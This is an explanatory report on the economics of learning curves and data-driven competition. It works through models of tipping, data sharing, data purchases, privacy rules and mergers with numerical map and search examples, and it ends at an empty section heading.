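When a firm learns from its customers, this month's sales make next month's product cheaper or better. A telephone network, by contrast, becomes more useful as soon as somebody joins. Economists first studied learning from sales in manufacturing, where they asked whether the firm that sold the most at the start would stay ahead permanently.

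### Learning by doing

Learning by doing means that a firm's unit cost falls as its total past output grows. Michael Spence's *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981) models competition between firms that learn this way. Suppose the first unit costs $10, and each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by a quarter. The second unit costs $7.50, the fourth $5.63 and the eighth $4.22. If learning stops at the fifteenth unit, every later unit costs $3.25.

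An extra early sale costs such a firm less than it appears to. If the firm plans to sell four units, it will spend $29.46 on them. If it wins one more customer, even at the very start, it will make five units and spend another $5.13, the cost of the fifth. So it should compare the revenue from that customer with $5.13, even though the unit it hands over may have cost $10. *学習効果と動態的市場競争*, a Japanese article by 李 on learning and competition, explains Spence's more general rule for a monopolist. A monopolist that knows its future demand and costs, and values future money as highly as present money, should set marginal revenue in every period equal to its marginal cost at the end, which can mean charging a low opening price to gain experience that lowers later costs.

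Learning doesn't by itself make a market inefficient. Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy (1997), in *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry*, found that the market outcome is always socially efficient when firms are too small to affect the price and can enter and leave freely. Each firm keeps what it learns, so it has a full incentive to pay for the experience. When firms pool data, part of the benefit goes to their rivals. Spence also considered learning that spills over between firms, which is the manufacturing equivalent of pooled data.

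Small firms may not stay small, however. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (1988) identifies conditions under which competition ends in monopoly and others under which it survives. In a central example from the 1985 version, a potential entrant facing a small, unrecoverable entry cost has no effect on the incumbent's behaviour. If the entrant expects the more experienced incumbent to undercut it, it has no reason to enter, because it couldn't earn back even that small cost.

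*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) studies two firms selling somewhat different products to a sequence of buyers. It gives conditions under which a firm that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. Under those conditions, learning makes the firms worse off, even though it benefits society. Each firm knows that the leader will earn more later, so the two compete those future profits away by charging low prices now.

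### What price wars cost

Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019), in *How Efficient Is Dynamic Competition?*, calculated how much society loses from this kind of competition. In their model, two firms can enter a market. One buyer arrives in each period and chooses between them and an established product. The firm that makes the sale moves down its learning curve. Each firm sets

price = unit cost + ordinary markup − value of its own next step − value of denying its rival a step,

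where the last term is weighted by the chance that the rival would otherwise make the sale.

With the learning curve above and an established product priced at $10, the model has three equilibria. The table shows the most and least aggressive equilibria, and what a planner who maximizes total surplus would choose. The surplus figures are totals over time, with later periods discounted.

| | Aggressive | Accommodative | Planner |
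|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening price | −$31.29 | $5.32 | $4.28 |
| Average long-run price | $8.28 | $5.24 | $3.25 |
| Firms in the long run | 1.08 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Consumer surplus ($) | 93.87 | 103.29 | 131.66 |
| Total surplus ($) | 96.02 | 105.45 | 110.45 |
| Deadweight loss | 13.1% | 4.5% | none |

In the aggressive equilibrium, each firm offers the first buyer almost $35 to take its product. The winner then charges about a dollar or less while its rival has made no sale, and in each such period the rival has a 22 per cent chance of leaving the market. Once the rival leaves, the survivor raises its price. In the accommodative equilibrium, both firms start with prices at about half of cost, and both survive.

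Even the aggressive equilibrium wastes only 13 per cent of the surplus the industry could have created. Besanko and colleagues repeated the calculation across a wide range of learning rates, product differences and other conditions. The median loss was 7.8 per cent, and the loss was below 20 per cent in 92 per cent of cases. When they made firms ignore the future when setting prices, the loss was at least as large in 80 per cent of cases and at least twice as large in 45 per cent. Price wars end quickly when they produce a monopoly, and where two firms survive, the extra variety for buyers partly offsets the cost of setting up the second.

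Consumers also do better than the long-run monopoly suggests. In both equilibria the firms' combined profit is only about $2, because they spend nearly all of their future gains on winning early customers. But later customers pay for what early ones receive. In the aggressive equilibrium, the first buyer gets almost $35, and those who arrive after the price war pay 58 per cent more than they would in the accommodative one. Consumers as a group are 9 per cent worse off.

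A ban on selling below cost would be a poor remedy. *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) showed that a firm may price below cost for reasons other than driving out its rival, and that it can drive out its rival even at prices that cover its costs. Cabral and Riordan concluded that banning predation might help or harm consumers, depending on the market. Besanko and colleagues saw little to gain from regulating price wars, but still favoured action against collusion and tactics such as long exclusive contracts.

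They expected their findings to extend to network effects, where scale raises demand instead of lowering cost. It is uncertain whether this holds for services that learn from data, because firms in the model stop learning after fifteen units and can pay people to buy. A free map app can't easily pay each new user $35, since people would sign up for the money and never open the app. Such firms compete mainly by improving their products.

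### When users make improvement cheaper

Yahoo, the leading search engine of the 1990s, sorted websites by hand. In 2001 Google began using records of its users' clicks, and by 2003 it led the market. Argenton and Prüfer argued in 2012 that search logs create a network effect that pushes search towards monopoly, and proposed that search engines share anonymized logs with one another. Their model covered only one period, so it couldn't show whether a leading search engine would keep investing once it had to share its logs.

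Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, built a model with many periods. Two firms offer a free service and earn the same advertising revenue from each user. They take turns to invest in quality. If firm 1's quality exceeds firm 2's by Δ, its market share is (1 + Δ)/2, so a lead of 1 wins everybody. A firm that had a share D of users in the previous period can raise its quality by x at a cost of

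γx²/2 + αx(1 − D).

Here γ measures how hard innovation is in general, and α measures how much a lack of user data adds to the cost. For a firm with every user, the cost is only the first term.

Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.4 and one firm starts with 70 per cent of users. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each firm looks only one turn ahead. An improvement of x brings in x/2 in revenue, so the best investment is x = 0.5 − 0.4(1 − D), unless a smaller investment captures the whole market. The leader invests 0.38 on its first turn, whereas a firm with 30 per cent of users would invest 0.22. If the firms pool their data, both face the lower cost and each invests 0.5.

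| Turn | Investor | Investment, separate data | Leader's share | Investment, pooled data | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 70% | | 70% |
| 1 | Leader | 0.38 | 89% | 0.50 | 95% |
| 2 | Rival | 0.14 | 82% | 0.50 | 70% |
| 3 | Leader | 0.36 | 100% | 0.50 | 95% |
| 4 | Rival | 0.10 | 95% | 0.50 | 70% |
| 5 | Leader | 0.10 | 100% | 0.50 | 95% |

When the firms don't share data, the leader's larger share makes its next improvement cheaper, and that improvement increases its share again. Economists call this tipping: an early lead reinforces itself and the market moves towards one dominant firm. A small lead can be enough. Prüfer and Schottmüller proved that the range of starting positions from which neither firm ever loses the whole market shrinks exponentially as the number of turns grows. With the figures above and thirty turns, that range covers less than 7 per cent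 of all possible starting positions.

After the market tips, both firms invest little. In the example, the rival spends a little to win 5 per cent of users, and the leader spends a little to win them back. A leader that cares more about the future can build a lead greater than 1, which makes the rival give up, and then stop investing. If α is at least 0.5, the rival always gives up, because a firm with no users would pay at least 0.5 for each unit of quality and earn only 0.5 from it. The leader still collects everyone's data, but mainly to deter a challenge.

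Investment stops completely partly because the model assumes that everybody uses one of the two services whatever its quality, so a monopolist gains nothing by improving. A real map provider could still attract people who now drive without a map, or persuade existing users to open the app more often. The model also omits prices. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright later included them and found that consumers may lose even when the leader is the more efficient firm.

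### Why some leads fade

A leader's unit cost eventually stops falling with experience. Suppose it has reached the $3.25 floor while its rival, about to make its fourth unit, still has a unit cost of $5.63. Each sale the rival makes then narrows the gap, which closes once the rival reaches its fifteenth unit. In Cabral and Riordan's model, some buyers always strongly prefer the rival's product, so the rival keeps selling and catches up unless it leaves the market first, as in the aggressive equilibrium above. A learning-curve lead therefore fades only if the follower can afford to stay in the market while its costs fall.

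In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, data lowers the cost of the next improvement, however good the service already is. The leader can always keep improving, so its rival can't catch up by waiting. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledged that a ceiling on quality would let the rival catch up, as happens with learning curves.

Suppose the leader has 80 per cent of users, and so a quality lead of 0.6, when it reaches the best quality possible. On its next turn the rival invests 0.18 and cuts the lead to 0.42. That brings it more users and makes innovation cheaper, so it invests 0.22 on the following turn. Its third investment closes the gap, and the market, which was about to tip, ends up evenly split. But if α is 0.5 or more and the rival has already lost every user, a rival that looks one turn ahead never starts to catch up.

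Some parts of a service can clearly only get so good. A travel-time estimate can't be better than exact, and on a busy motorway it may be nearly exact with a fifth of the data. Other parts can always be improved, because new roads open and people search for things nobody has searched for before. Prüfer and Schottmüller also let quality decay, which lowers the better service's quality by more because it has more to lose. With the figures used here, their condition for tipping still holds if quality decays by less than about 9.5 per cent a turn, though the leader then has to keep investing a little.

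The cost formula also assumes that a firm's handicap depends on its share of users, not their number, and this assumption matters as much as the missing ceiling. Under the formula, a map with a tenth of the market is equally handicapped whether it has a hundred drivers or ten million. But if ten million drivers provide nearly all the useful data, the handicap disappears, and so does the reason for tipping. How much an extra user's data is worth at that scale has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from web search.

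### New entrants and neighbouring markets

Prüfer and Schottmüller found that if a newcomer to a tipped market has innovation costs no lower than the incumbent's, its first investment must produce a product good enough to win more than half the market, or it will eventually lose. A newcomer with better technology can succeed from a smaller start, but some will still fail or never try. The incumbent may buy such a firm and combine the firm's technology with its own data. That puts the technology to use, but leaves the incumbent without a rival to make it keep improving.

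User data can also help a firm that dominates one market dominate another. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one makes it cheaper to improve quality in the other. Their example is Google's move from search into maps. Many searches were about places, so Google had a lot of geographical data before it launched a map, while makers of paper maps had nothing comparable. A firm that dominates its home market can enter a connected one with an advantage, come to dominate it too, and move on to the next. It may even enter a market that is unprofitable by itself, because data from that market improves its original service. Established firms in the connected market can sometimes prevent this by improving their own products first, until matching them would cost the newcomer too much.

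### Sharing the data

When firms have to share user data, a larger share of users no longer makes innovation cheaper, which removes the cause of tipping. In the table, the leader's share moves between 95 and 70 per cent because the firms take turns, but neither drives out the other. Both keep investing 0.5 a turn, five times as much as in the tipped market. The model leaves out the risk that firms will collect less data if they must share it, because it assumes that data is a free by-product of use.

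Users gain from the extra quality, and more of them can use the service that suits them better. Sharing also makes improvements cheaper. The effect on total surplus is ambiguous, however, because two firms now pay for improvements. In the example, they spend 0.25 over each pair of turns, compared with about 0.05 after tipping. Total advertising revenue is fixed, so each firm invests only to take users from the other, and some of the spending may be wasteful. Prüfer and Schottmüller's numerical results suggest that the benefits of sharing outweigh the costs when data matters a lot for innovation (a high α), but that sharing may do more harm than good when data matters little.

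Platforms sometimes have to experiment to get useful data. A mapping company, for example, can find out whether a new back road is quick only by sending somebody down it. Jagadeesan and colleagues model platforms that have to experiment in this way, and consider what happens when one enters the market before the other. Suppose the best algorithm would give a user 60 points of value if it learned from that user alone and 90 if it learned from everyone. The first platform gets all the users and can keep them by giving them only 60, because that is the most a newcomer could offer the first person to switch. Users can therefore end up with the worst outcome possible when platforms keep their data separate, even if the newcomer has a better algorithm.

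Shared data removes that protection but encourages free-riding. In one case that Jagadeesan and colleagues constructed, where users care about the future as much as the present, sharing gives a result between the worst and best outcomes with separate data. In the example, that is somewhere between 60 and 90. A regulator should want sharing if it expects the market to settle near 60, but not if it could steer users towards the best separate service.

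### Who should buy the data?

Firms can also buy data from outside. *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (Dong, Elzayn and colleagues, 2019) models two firms that can each try to buy a batch of data at a fixed price. Only one can buy it, and if both try, the buyer is chosen at random. A firm with more data makes fewer errors. Users switch firms after a certain number of errors in a row, so the more accurate firm has the larger market share.

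Suppose one map has 300,000 trip records, its rival has 100,000, and another 100,000 are for sale. Each map's error rate is inversely proportional to its number of records, and users switch maps after two errors in a row.

| Who gets the data | Larger firm's error rate | Smaller firm's error rate | Larger firm's share | Average error for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | 12% | 90% | 4.8% |
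| Larger firm | 3% | 12% | 94% | 3.5% |
| Smaller firm | 4% | 6% | 69% | 4.6% |

Users do best if the larger firm gets the data, since most of them use its map. The larger firm would gain only 4 percentage points of market share by buying the data, but it would lose 21 points if its rival bought it. At a price equal to 20 per cent of the market's revenue, both firms therefore try to buy, although both would be better off if neither did. Each succeeds half the time, so competition for the data reduces the larger firm's expected share from 90 to 82 per cent, even though users would prefer that share to rise.

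Users get the best result when the larger firm buys the data because it fears a competitor. This doesn't support monopoly, because a firm with no rival would have every user with or without the new data and so wouldn't pay for it.

Dong and colleagues state as a theorem that users prefer the larger firm to buy data, and compare this to the under-provision that Katz and Shapiro found in networks, but their formulas don't support this in every case. The paper discusses the possibilities that users switch after a single error and that errors fall with the square root of the amount of data. If both hold, and a map with 100,000 records is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the average error is 6.7 per cent when the larger firm buys and 6.4 per cent when the smaller one does. This is because, under these assumptions, more people use the worse map and new data improves it more. Whether concentrating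 data helps users therefore depends on how readily they leave a worse service and how quickly the returns to data diminish.

### When rivals become alike

Average quality can be misleading when people choose among services. *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022) simulated 18 competing prediction services on seven datasets. Each service started with 50 to 200 examples and, over 10,000 rounds, learned from the users who chose it. In some runs, the services could also buy up to 400 more examples by offering users a financial benefit.

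Buying data made the services more accurate on average. On a dataset of hand postures, for instance, average accuracy rose from 40.5 to 46.4 per cent. But the accuracy of the service each user chose often fell. On an insurance dataset, it dropped from 87.5 to 81.4 per cent.

Without purchases, services specialized in the kinds of users they attracted. Purchases made the services more alike, so they were more likely to be wrong about the same person. For example, one map might be good in cities and another in the countryside, with each right on 60 per cent of trips. If they are never wrong on the same trip, a person who always picks the better map for the journey never gets a bad route. If both improve to 80 per cent but fail on the same trips, that person gets a bad route on one trip in five.

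The effect depends on users being partly able to tell in advance which service will be right for them. In the simulation, users were more likely to choose a correct prediction than a wrong one. If they had chosen at random, only average accuracy would have mattered, and buying data would have helped users. The services also began with very little data, which leaves more room for specialization than in a market of large, well-trained systems.

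Pooling data might reduce variety in the same way, since five map apps that learn from the same reports may all miss the same closed bridge. But Kwon and colleagues didn't test pooling, and firms can still build different products from the same data.

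## 2020 to 2023: the leader may be the efficient firm and consumers may still lose

Unlike the firms in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a firm that charges for its service can sell below cost until it has learned enough from its users to catch up. Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020) models two firms that set prices in every period and whose products improve as they serve more customers. In the basic model, the firm that creates more value in the long run always wins, even if it starts with less data, but users may get very little of that value.

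*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023), the published version of the paper, also covers privacy rules and takeovers of firms for their data. The calculations below use the 2020 formulas.

### How an entrant without data can win

Every user in the model wants one subscription per period, values quality equally and can switch at no cost, so the firm with the better offer gets all the users. Suppose each period is a year and a map costs $10 per user to supply. The incumbent's map has a stand-alone value of $15 to each user, before any learning. Serving everybody for one year adds $10 to a map's value, and further years add nothing. The incumbent has already served everybody for a year, so its map is worth $25 and it can offer each user a surplus of $15 without making a loss.

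The entrant has no data, but its map has a stand-alone value of $15 + a. The discount factor is 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. A dollar every year is worth $10 today if the payments start now and $9 if they start next year.

1. To win this year, the entrant must offer a surplus of $15. Its map is worth only 5 + a dollars more than it costs, so it loses 10 − a dollars on each user.
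2. From next year, its map is better than the incumbent's by a. It can charge that much above cost every year, which is worth 9a today.
3. Entry pays if 9a is at least 10 − a, so a must be at least 1.

An entrant with a stand-alone advantage of $1 can therefore replace an incumbent whose map is currently $9 better. The incumbent could keep the entrant out for a year by selling below cost, but the entrant would make the same offer the next year.

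This outcome also maximizes total surplus. The incumbent's map would create $15 of surplus per user every year, worth $150 today. The entrant's would create 5 + a dollars this year and 15 + a dollars every year after that, worth 140 + 10a dollars today. The entrant's total is higher when a exceeds 1, which is also when it wins. Hagiu and Wright proved that the two conditions coincide for learning curves of almost any shape.

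An entrant with better technology doesn't need a stand-alone advantage. If its algorithm could turn a year of data into $12 of extra value instead of $10, it would lose $10 on each user this year and then earn $2 a year, a stream of earnings worth $18 today. Data protects the incumbent much better when learning is slow. If an entrant had to serve everybody for five years before data made its map worth $10 more, it would need a stand-alone advantage of $4.10. With ten years, it would need $6.51. It would also have to finance years of losses, which firms in the model can always do.

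The efficiency result also depends on competition having no end date. If both firms knew the market would last only two years, total surplus would be higher with the entrant once its advantage exceeded $5.26, but the incumbent would keep the market until that advantage reached $6.79. Blocking the entrant in the first year would stop it from learning in time for the second.

### Users get what the loser could offer

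The winner only has to match the best offer its rival is willing to make. If the entrant's advantage is $2, the incumbent loses but can still offer users a surplus of $15, so the entrant gives them $15.

If the advantage is only 50 cents, the entrant loses. Winning this year would earn it 50 cents per user each year from next year on, which is worth $4.50 today, so it is willing to lose up to $4.50 on each user this year. The entrant's map is worth $5.50 more to a user than it costs to provide, so its best offer is worth $10 to the user. The incumbent matches that offer and keeps the remaining $5 of surplus from its own map.

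The winner's learning doesn't improve the loser's offer and can even make that offer worse. For example, two firms might launch maps without any data, one with a stand-alone value of $15 and the other $14.10, each costing $10 a year per user to supply. If the weaker firm won the first year, its data would let it hold off its rival and earn $1 per user each year from then on, worth $9 today. It is therefore willing to lose $9 on each first-year user and can offer a surplus of $13.10. The stronger firm matches this by charging $1.90 and wins. A year later its map is worth $25, and the weaker firm, which can no longer hope to catch up, stops selling below cost and offers a surplus of only $4.10. The winner raises its price to $20.90, so each user's surplus falls by $9 even though the map is worth $10 more.

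Users in this example are still better off than they would be if maps couldn't learn, because competition for the first year gives each of them an extra $9. But learning creates $90 of total surplus per user, and the winning firm keeps the other $81. People who join after the first year gain nothing from the learning.

This extreme split comes from the assumption that everyone has the same tastes and buys one subscription whatever the price. Hagiu and Wright acknowledged that users would probably get some of the benefit in a more general model. In the model, a rival that has fallen too far behind also stops offering low prices to win users, and they expected this effect to be more robust.

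### Forced data sharing

If users get what the losing firm can offer, giving that firm more data should help users. It does if the transfer is a surprise. When the entrant with the 50-cent advantage unexpectedly receives the incumbent's data, users' surplus rises from $10 to $15 a year.

A data-sharing rule can have a different effect when firms expect it. Suppose the incumbent must share its data after one year. The entrant no longer needs to win users in the first year to learn, so it stops selling below cost. The incumbent can then win that year with a worse offer. After that, the entrant has the same data and a better map, so it takes over the market.

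| Entrant's advantage | Data sharing | User's surplus, year 1 | User's surplus, later years | Discounted consumer surplus | Discounted total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | No | $10.00 | $10.00 | $100.00 | $150.00 |
| $0.50 | After a year | $5.50 | $15.00 | $140.50 | $154.50 |
| $2.00 | No | $15.00 | $15.00 | $150.00 | $160.00 |
| $2.00 | After a year | $7.00 | $15.00 | $142.00 | $168.00 |

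The sharing rule helps users when the entrant would otherwise have remained a weak competitor. If the entrant was going to win anyway, users already had a surplus of $15 a year, and the rule only removes the first year's low price. Total surplus rises in both cases because nobody has to use the entrant's map while it is still improving.

With these numbers, sharing helps users if the entrant's advantage is below about $0.91 and hurts them if it is between $0.91 and $10. Although the harmful range is wide, sharing lowers consumer surplus by at most about $9 there, compared with a $90 gain when the entrant has no stand-alone advantage. A regulator that couldn't tell how good the entrant was might therefore favor sharing.

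Uncertainty about when the incumbent must share its data makes sharing less attractive. If there is a 50 per cent chance each year that it has to do so, consumer surplus is $133.50 with the weaker entrant and $138.40 with the stronger one. Both figures are lower than when sharing is certain after a year. A long court case could have this effect, because the entrant would compete less hard while it waited.

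### When the price is stuck at zero

All these results depend on the entrant being able to compensate users for its worse map by charging a low price. If both maps have to be free, users choose the one that is better today. The entrant then needs a stand-alone advantage of $10 instead of $1. Until it has that advantage, no individual has a reason to try it, because one person's data wouldn't noticeably improve it.

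An entrant with an advantage of $2 would therefore never get any users, although total surplus would be $160 with its map and $150 with the incumbent's. Even with an advantage of $9.90, the entrant would get no users, although it could create $239 of total surplus per user, compared with $150 for the incumbent.

This case deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because most of the services in this debate are free. It also reverses the argument against data sharing. Users of a free service have no introductory discount to lose, so in this example sharing can only help them. With the $2 entrant, they would use the incumbent's map for a year and then switch to the entrant's, which is $2 better.

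Real free services fall between the two cases, because an entrant can show fewer ads or add features that lose money, but it can cut ads only until none are left.

### Privacy rules can protect the incumbent

A rule that limits what firms can learn from each user does little to an incumbent that has already learned all it needs. Hagiu and Wright (2021) pointed out in *Data-enabled learning* that such a rule slows down the entrant, so users may end up worse off.

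In the paid maps example, the entrant has a $2 advantage. If a new privacy rule means that it needs five years of users to learn what it could previously learn in one, it now needs an advantage of $4.10, so it can't win. It is also too far behind to gain from selling below cost, and its best offer falls to $7. Discounted consumer surplus drops from $150 to $70.

A regulator would have to weigh that loss against the value of the privacy itself, which the calculation leaves out. Hagiu and Wright noted that the problem arises with rules that apply equally to everyone. A rule aimed only at the incumbent might help entrants.

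### When the map learns only about you

When a service uses each person's data to improve only that person's experience, it creates a switching cost instead of a network effect, and the cost can grow with use, as Hagiu (2024) emphasized in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*. For example, the map's $10 improvement could come from data on one driver's routes and habits rather than data on traffic.

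The entrant still needs an advantage of $1 to win, but when it loses, users do much better than under across-user learning. With an entrant advantage of 50 cents, discounted consumer surplus is $145, compared with $100 under across-user learning. A driver who tries the entrant's map for a year will then have two maps adapted to her habits, and two firms competing for her on nearly equal terms. That prospect is worth $135 today, and the entrant also offers her a $10 surplus in the first year, so the incumbent has to match $145 to keep her. Under across-user learning it doesn't have to offer as much, because one driver's trial year wouldn't improve the entrant's map.

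In this case, users can also solve the zero-price problem themselves. A patient driver will accept a worse free map for a year if it will be better for her in every later year, which is the same calculation the entrant made. She puts up with the worse map while her use trains it, and she gets the whole benefit of that training.

A data-sharing rule would reduce consumer surplus here from $145 to $140.50, because the threat of losing the driver already forces the incumbent to make a good offer. The same rule raised consumer surplus by $40.50 when the data was about traffic.

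### When users wait for one another

Real map services learn from all their users' data and from each driver's own history, and the combination can trap users with the worse service. Suppose two free maps start with no data. If everybody uses the same map for a year, it becomes $10 better for each of them, and each driver's own history adds another $4. One map has a well-known brand, and the other is $3 a year better. All users would gain if everybody chose the better map.

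But if everyone expects the others to choose the well-known brand, nobody gains by leaving. A driver who tried the better map for a year and then joined the crowd would gain $3 this year. Next year she would lose $4, worth $3.60 today, because the well-known map would have no data on her habits. If she stayed with the better map for good, she would miss the $10 benefit of everyone else's data. The better map needs an advantage of at least $3.60 to draw drivers away. Without either kind of learning, any advantage would be enough.

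Users' expectations also matter when a map improves so quickly that this year's users benefit from one another's data, or when people pay once for a product they will use for years. In both cases, Hagiu and Wright found that the market remains efficient if users coordinate on the choice that is best for them, but that the incumbent wins too often if users expect others to stay with it.

Hagiu and Wright thought such expectations would matter less for data than for ordinary networks. People join a social network because their friends are there, but few choose a map based on how much data they expect it to collect. Firms can also buy data more easily than they can acquire customers. The 2021 article concluded that policymakers should worry less about lock-in from data than from traditional network effects. That is reasonable for services that compete on price. When services are free, short-sighted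 users avoid the coordination problem but still choose whichever map is better today, so the incumbent keeps its full $10 lead.

### Does better data improve the offer?

This report has so far considered only data that improves products. Firms also use data to target ads and to find out how much each customer will pay. *Data and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) proposed a test that covers all of these uses.

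In their framework, each firm chooses how good a deal, u, to offer its users. A better deal can mean a lower price, higher quality or fewer ads. Its revenue per user, r(u, d), depends on the deal and on the quality of the firm's data, d. Better data makes each user more profitable, so the firm tries harder to attract users. It may also change how much revenue the firm gives up to improve the deal, which can strengthen or counteract that incentive.

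When a better deal for users adds nothing to fixed costs, better data leads a firm to offer one if it lowers the fraction of revenue per user that the firm would give up to make each user a dollar better off. In symbols, data is pro-competitive when ∂² ln r/∂u∂d is positive, where r is revenue per user, u is the value each user gets, and d is the quality of the firm's data. This test doesn't require an estimate of demand.

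If a map costs nothing to supply and sells for $4, cutting the price by $1 gives up 25 per cent of the revenue from each user. If data then makes the map worth $2 more to users, the firm could charge $6 and leave them as well off as before, and a $1 cut from that price would give up only 17 per cent. Each extra user now brings in more revenue, and attracting one takes no larger a price cut, so the firm passes on part of the improvement to users.

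Suppose an online shop sells 100 films, and the amounts a customer would pay for them are spread evenly from nothing to $10. At $3 each, the customer buys 70 films for $210. Cutting the price enough to make the customer a dollar better off costs the shop only 57 cents, or 0.27 per cent of its revenue, because the customer also buys more films. Then the shop gets data showing exactly what the customer would pay for each of the other 30 films, and sells them at those prices for another $45. A general price cut no longer brings in extra sales, so making the customer a dollar better off costs a full dollar, or 0.39 per cent of the new revenue. The shop therefore has a reason to raise its $3 price. De Cornière and Taylor proved that data is always anti-competitive in this kind of market, where people do all their shopping in one place.

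Ad targeting can harm or help a site's users. If targeting makes every ad slot more valuable by the same amount, a site may show more ads and annoy its users. If it makes advertisers less sensitive to price, the site may show fewer ads and charge more for each. A site that earns more when people stay longer may also spend the extra revenue on better content.

The test also applies to data sharing. When rivals respond to a better deal by improving their own, giving one firm more data improves every firm's offer if the data is pro-competitive and worsens every offer if it isn't. The test is less suited to cases where data affects users differently. For example, firms that know where each customer lives may offer discounts to those nearest their rivals, which often intensifies competition.

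Hagiu and Wright's maps pass the test, although users in their model gain nothing from the winner's learning. The results differ because de Cornière and Taylor let users have different tastes, so a firm with a better product can win more of them by improving its offer. In a standard version with two firms, a firm whose map becomes worth $3 more to users raises its price by only $1, and its rival cuts its price by $1, so users of both maps gain.

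### Better offers now, fewer rivals later

Data that improves a firm's offer also makes the firm harder to compete with. De Cornière and Taylor (2020) concluded in *Data and Competition*, an earlier version of the framework, that data is a barrier to entry only if it is pro-competitive. A firm that uses data to extract more from its customers makes it easier for a rival to enter and collects less data in future.

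In an interview reported in PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, de Cornière advised competition authorities not to accuse a firm of exploiting users and excluding rivals at the same time. Taylor suggested checking how firms use their data, for instance by measuring whether people use a search service more after its algorithm improves.

The advice makes sense for a single use of data at a single time. But one firm can use the same location history to improve its traffic forecasts and to sell ads, and a good offer can later become a bad one. In the example of the two new maps, the winner charged $1.90 while its rival was a threat and $20.90 a year later, when it faced less competition but still used data in the same way.

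### Mergers between firms in different markets

Companies sometimes merge so that one can use the other's data. Microsoft, for example, bought LinkedIn partly to improve its software for managing customer relationships. *Data-Driven Mergers* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2023) studies a monopolist whose data is useful to two competing firms in another market. It finds that the effect of a merger depends on whether the monopolist could have sold its data without merging.

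Suppose a map monopolist has location data that would improve restaurant guides. The map costs nothing to supply, and q million people subscribe when the price is 20 − 10q dollars. Two guides compete for a million diners with different tastes. Data from each million map users would make a guide worth $10 more to a diner. The monopolist prefers to supply data to only one guide, whether or not it has merged with one, because competition between two equally good guides would pass most of the benefit to diners.

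| Arrangement | Map price | Map users' surplus ($m) | Diners' gain from the data ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, no data sales | $10.00 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Map merged with one guide | $7.65 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Separate firms, data sold to one guide | $6.67 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

(The figures come from solving the paper's main example with a particular demand curve.)

If the monopolist can't sell its data, a merger helps everyone who uses the map or the guides. The merged firm earns more from each map user's data, so it cuts the price of the map to attract more users, and diners get a better guide.

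If the monopolist can sell its data, the same merger hurts both groups. An independent map company sells to the highest bidder, and a guide will bid more if it fears competing against a rival that has the data. The company therefore cuts its price even further to collect more data and raise the bids. After a merger, it owns one of the guides and no longer needs to raise bids, so it collects less data.

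If both guides had as much data as the independent map company collects, diners would gain $13.3 million instead of $7.2 million. This is the familiar advantage of pooled data, but neither the merger nor the market gives both guides the data.

When firms use data to extract more money from diners, a merger lowers the price of the map but leaves diners worse off, whether or not the firms could have traded data without merging. A competition authority would then have to decide whether gains in one market can make up for losses in another.

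An authority also has to ask why the firms weren't trading data. A merger may solve a real problem if the firms didn't trust each other to keep the data safe, but it may be a way around privacy law if that law prevented the sale. The authority should also consider whether sales were likely to start soon. When Google bought Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, the Australian competition authority thought an independent Fitbit would probably have begun supplying health data to other companies.

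De Cornière and Taylor assumed that both guides stay in business, so their results leave out the risk that the guide without data will close. They also assumed that the map company collects more data by offering people a better deal. If it instead tracks its existing users more closely, a merger that encourages data collection could leave them worse off.

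## 2019 to 2026: users do not count what their data does to others

In the restaurant example, the map company supplied only one guide, although a second copy of the data would have cost it nothing. Data is non-rival, meaning any number of firms can use it without using it up. One person's data also reveals facts about other people, since neighbours tend to drive the same roads. Whoever sells, shares or withholds data therefore affects people who have no say in the decision. Economists call such effects externalities. A network effect is a helpful externality and leads to under-provision, but data can also have harmful externalities, which lead firms to collect too much.

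### Firms that hoard data

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) asked who should own data if everybody could use it at once. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's output is its labour multiplied by D^η, where D is the data it can use and η measures how much data matters. Each use of the product adds to D.

Suppose a maker of self-driving cars has five rivals of the same size, their data is as useful to it as its own, and η is 0.05. If all six firms share their data, each has six times as much for a given amount of driving, and output rises by 9.4 per cent with the same workers. The extra driving produces more data, which brings the gain to 9.9 per cent. With a hundred rivals the gain would be 27 per cent, because each firm would get far more data from sharing.

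When a firm controls the data, it sells too little of it, because it ignores the benefit to its rivals' customers and fears that a buyer will use the data to displace it. It may also use its own customers' data too freely, because it doesn't bear the full harm to their privacy. Adding rivals doesn't make firms sell more, because they hold data back for fear of being displaced. Jones and Tonetti gave the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. Each hospital could train it on its own patients' images. Software trained on every hospital's images would help doctors everywhere, but a hospital might not gain enough from selling its images to make that happen.

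Jones and Tonetti propose letting consumers own their data and sell it to every firm that wants it. In their numerical examples, this comes close to the best possible outcome. Their model leaves out firms that use data to charge some customers more, and it assumes that more data can keep improving products without limit. They only suspected that their main results would hold if more data eventually stopped improving products.

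Consumers would also lose something. Jones and Tonetti pointed out in *Consumers should own their data* that car buyers now give Tesla exclusive rights to their driving data as part of the price. If they could sell that data elsewhere, the car would cost more, though fees from other firms might make up the difference.

### Too little data or too much

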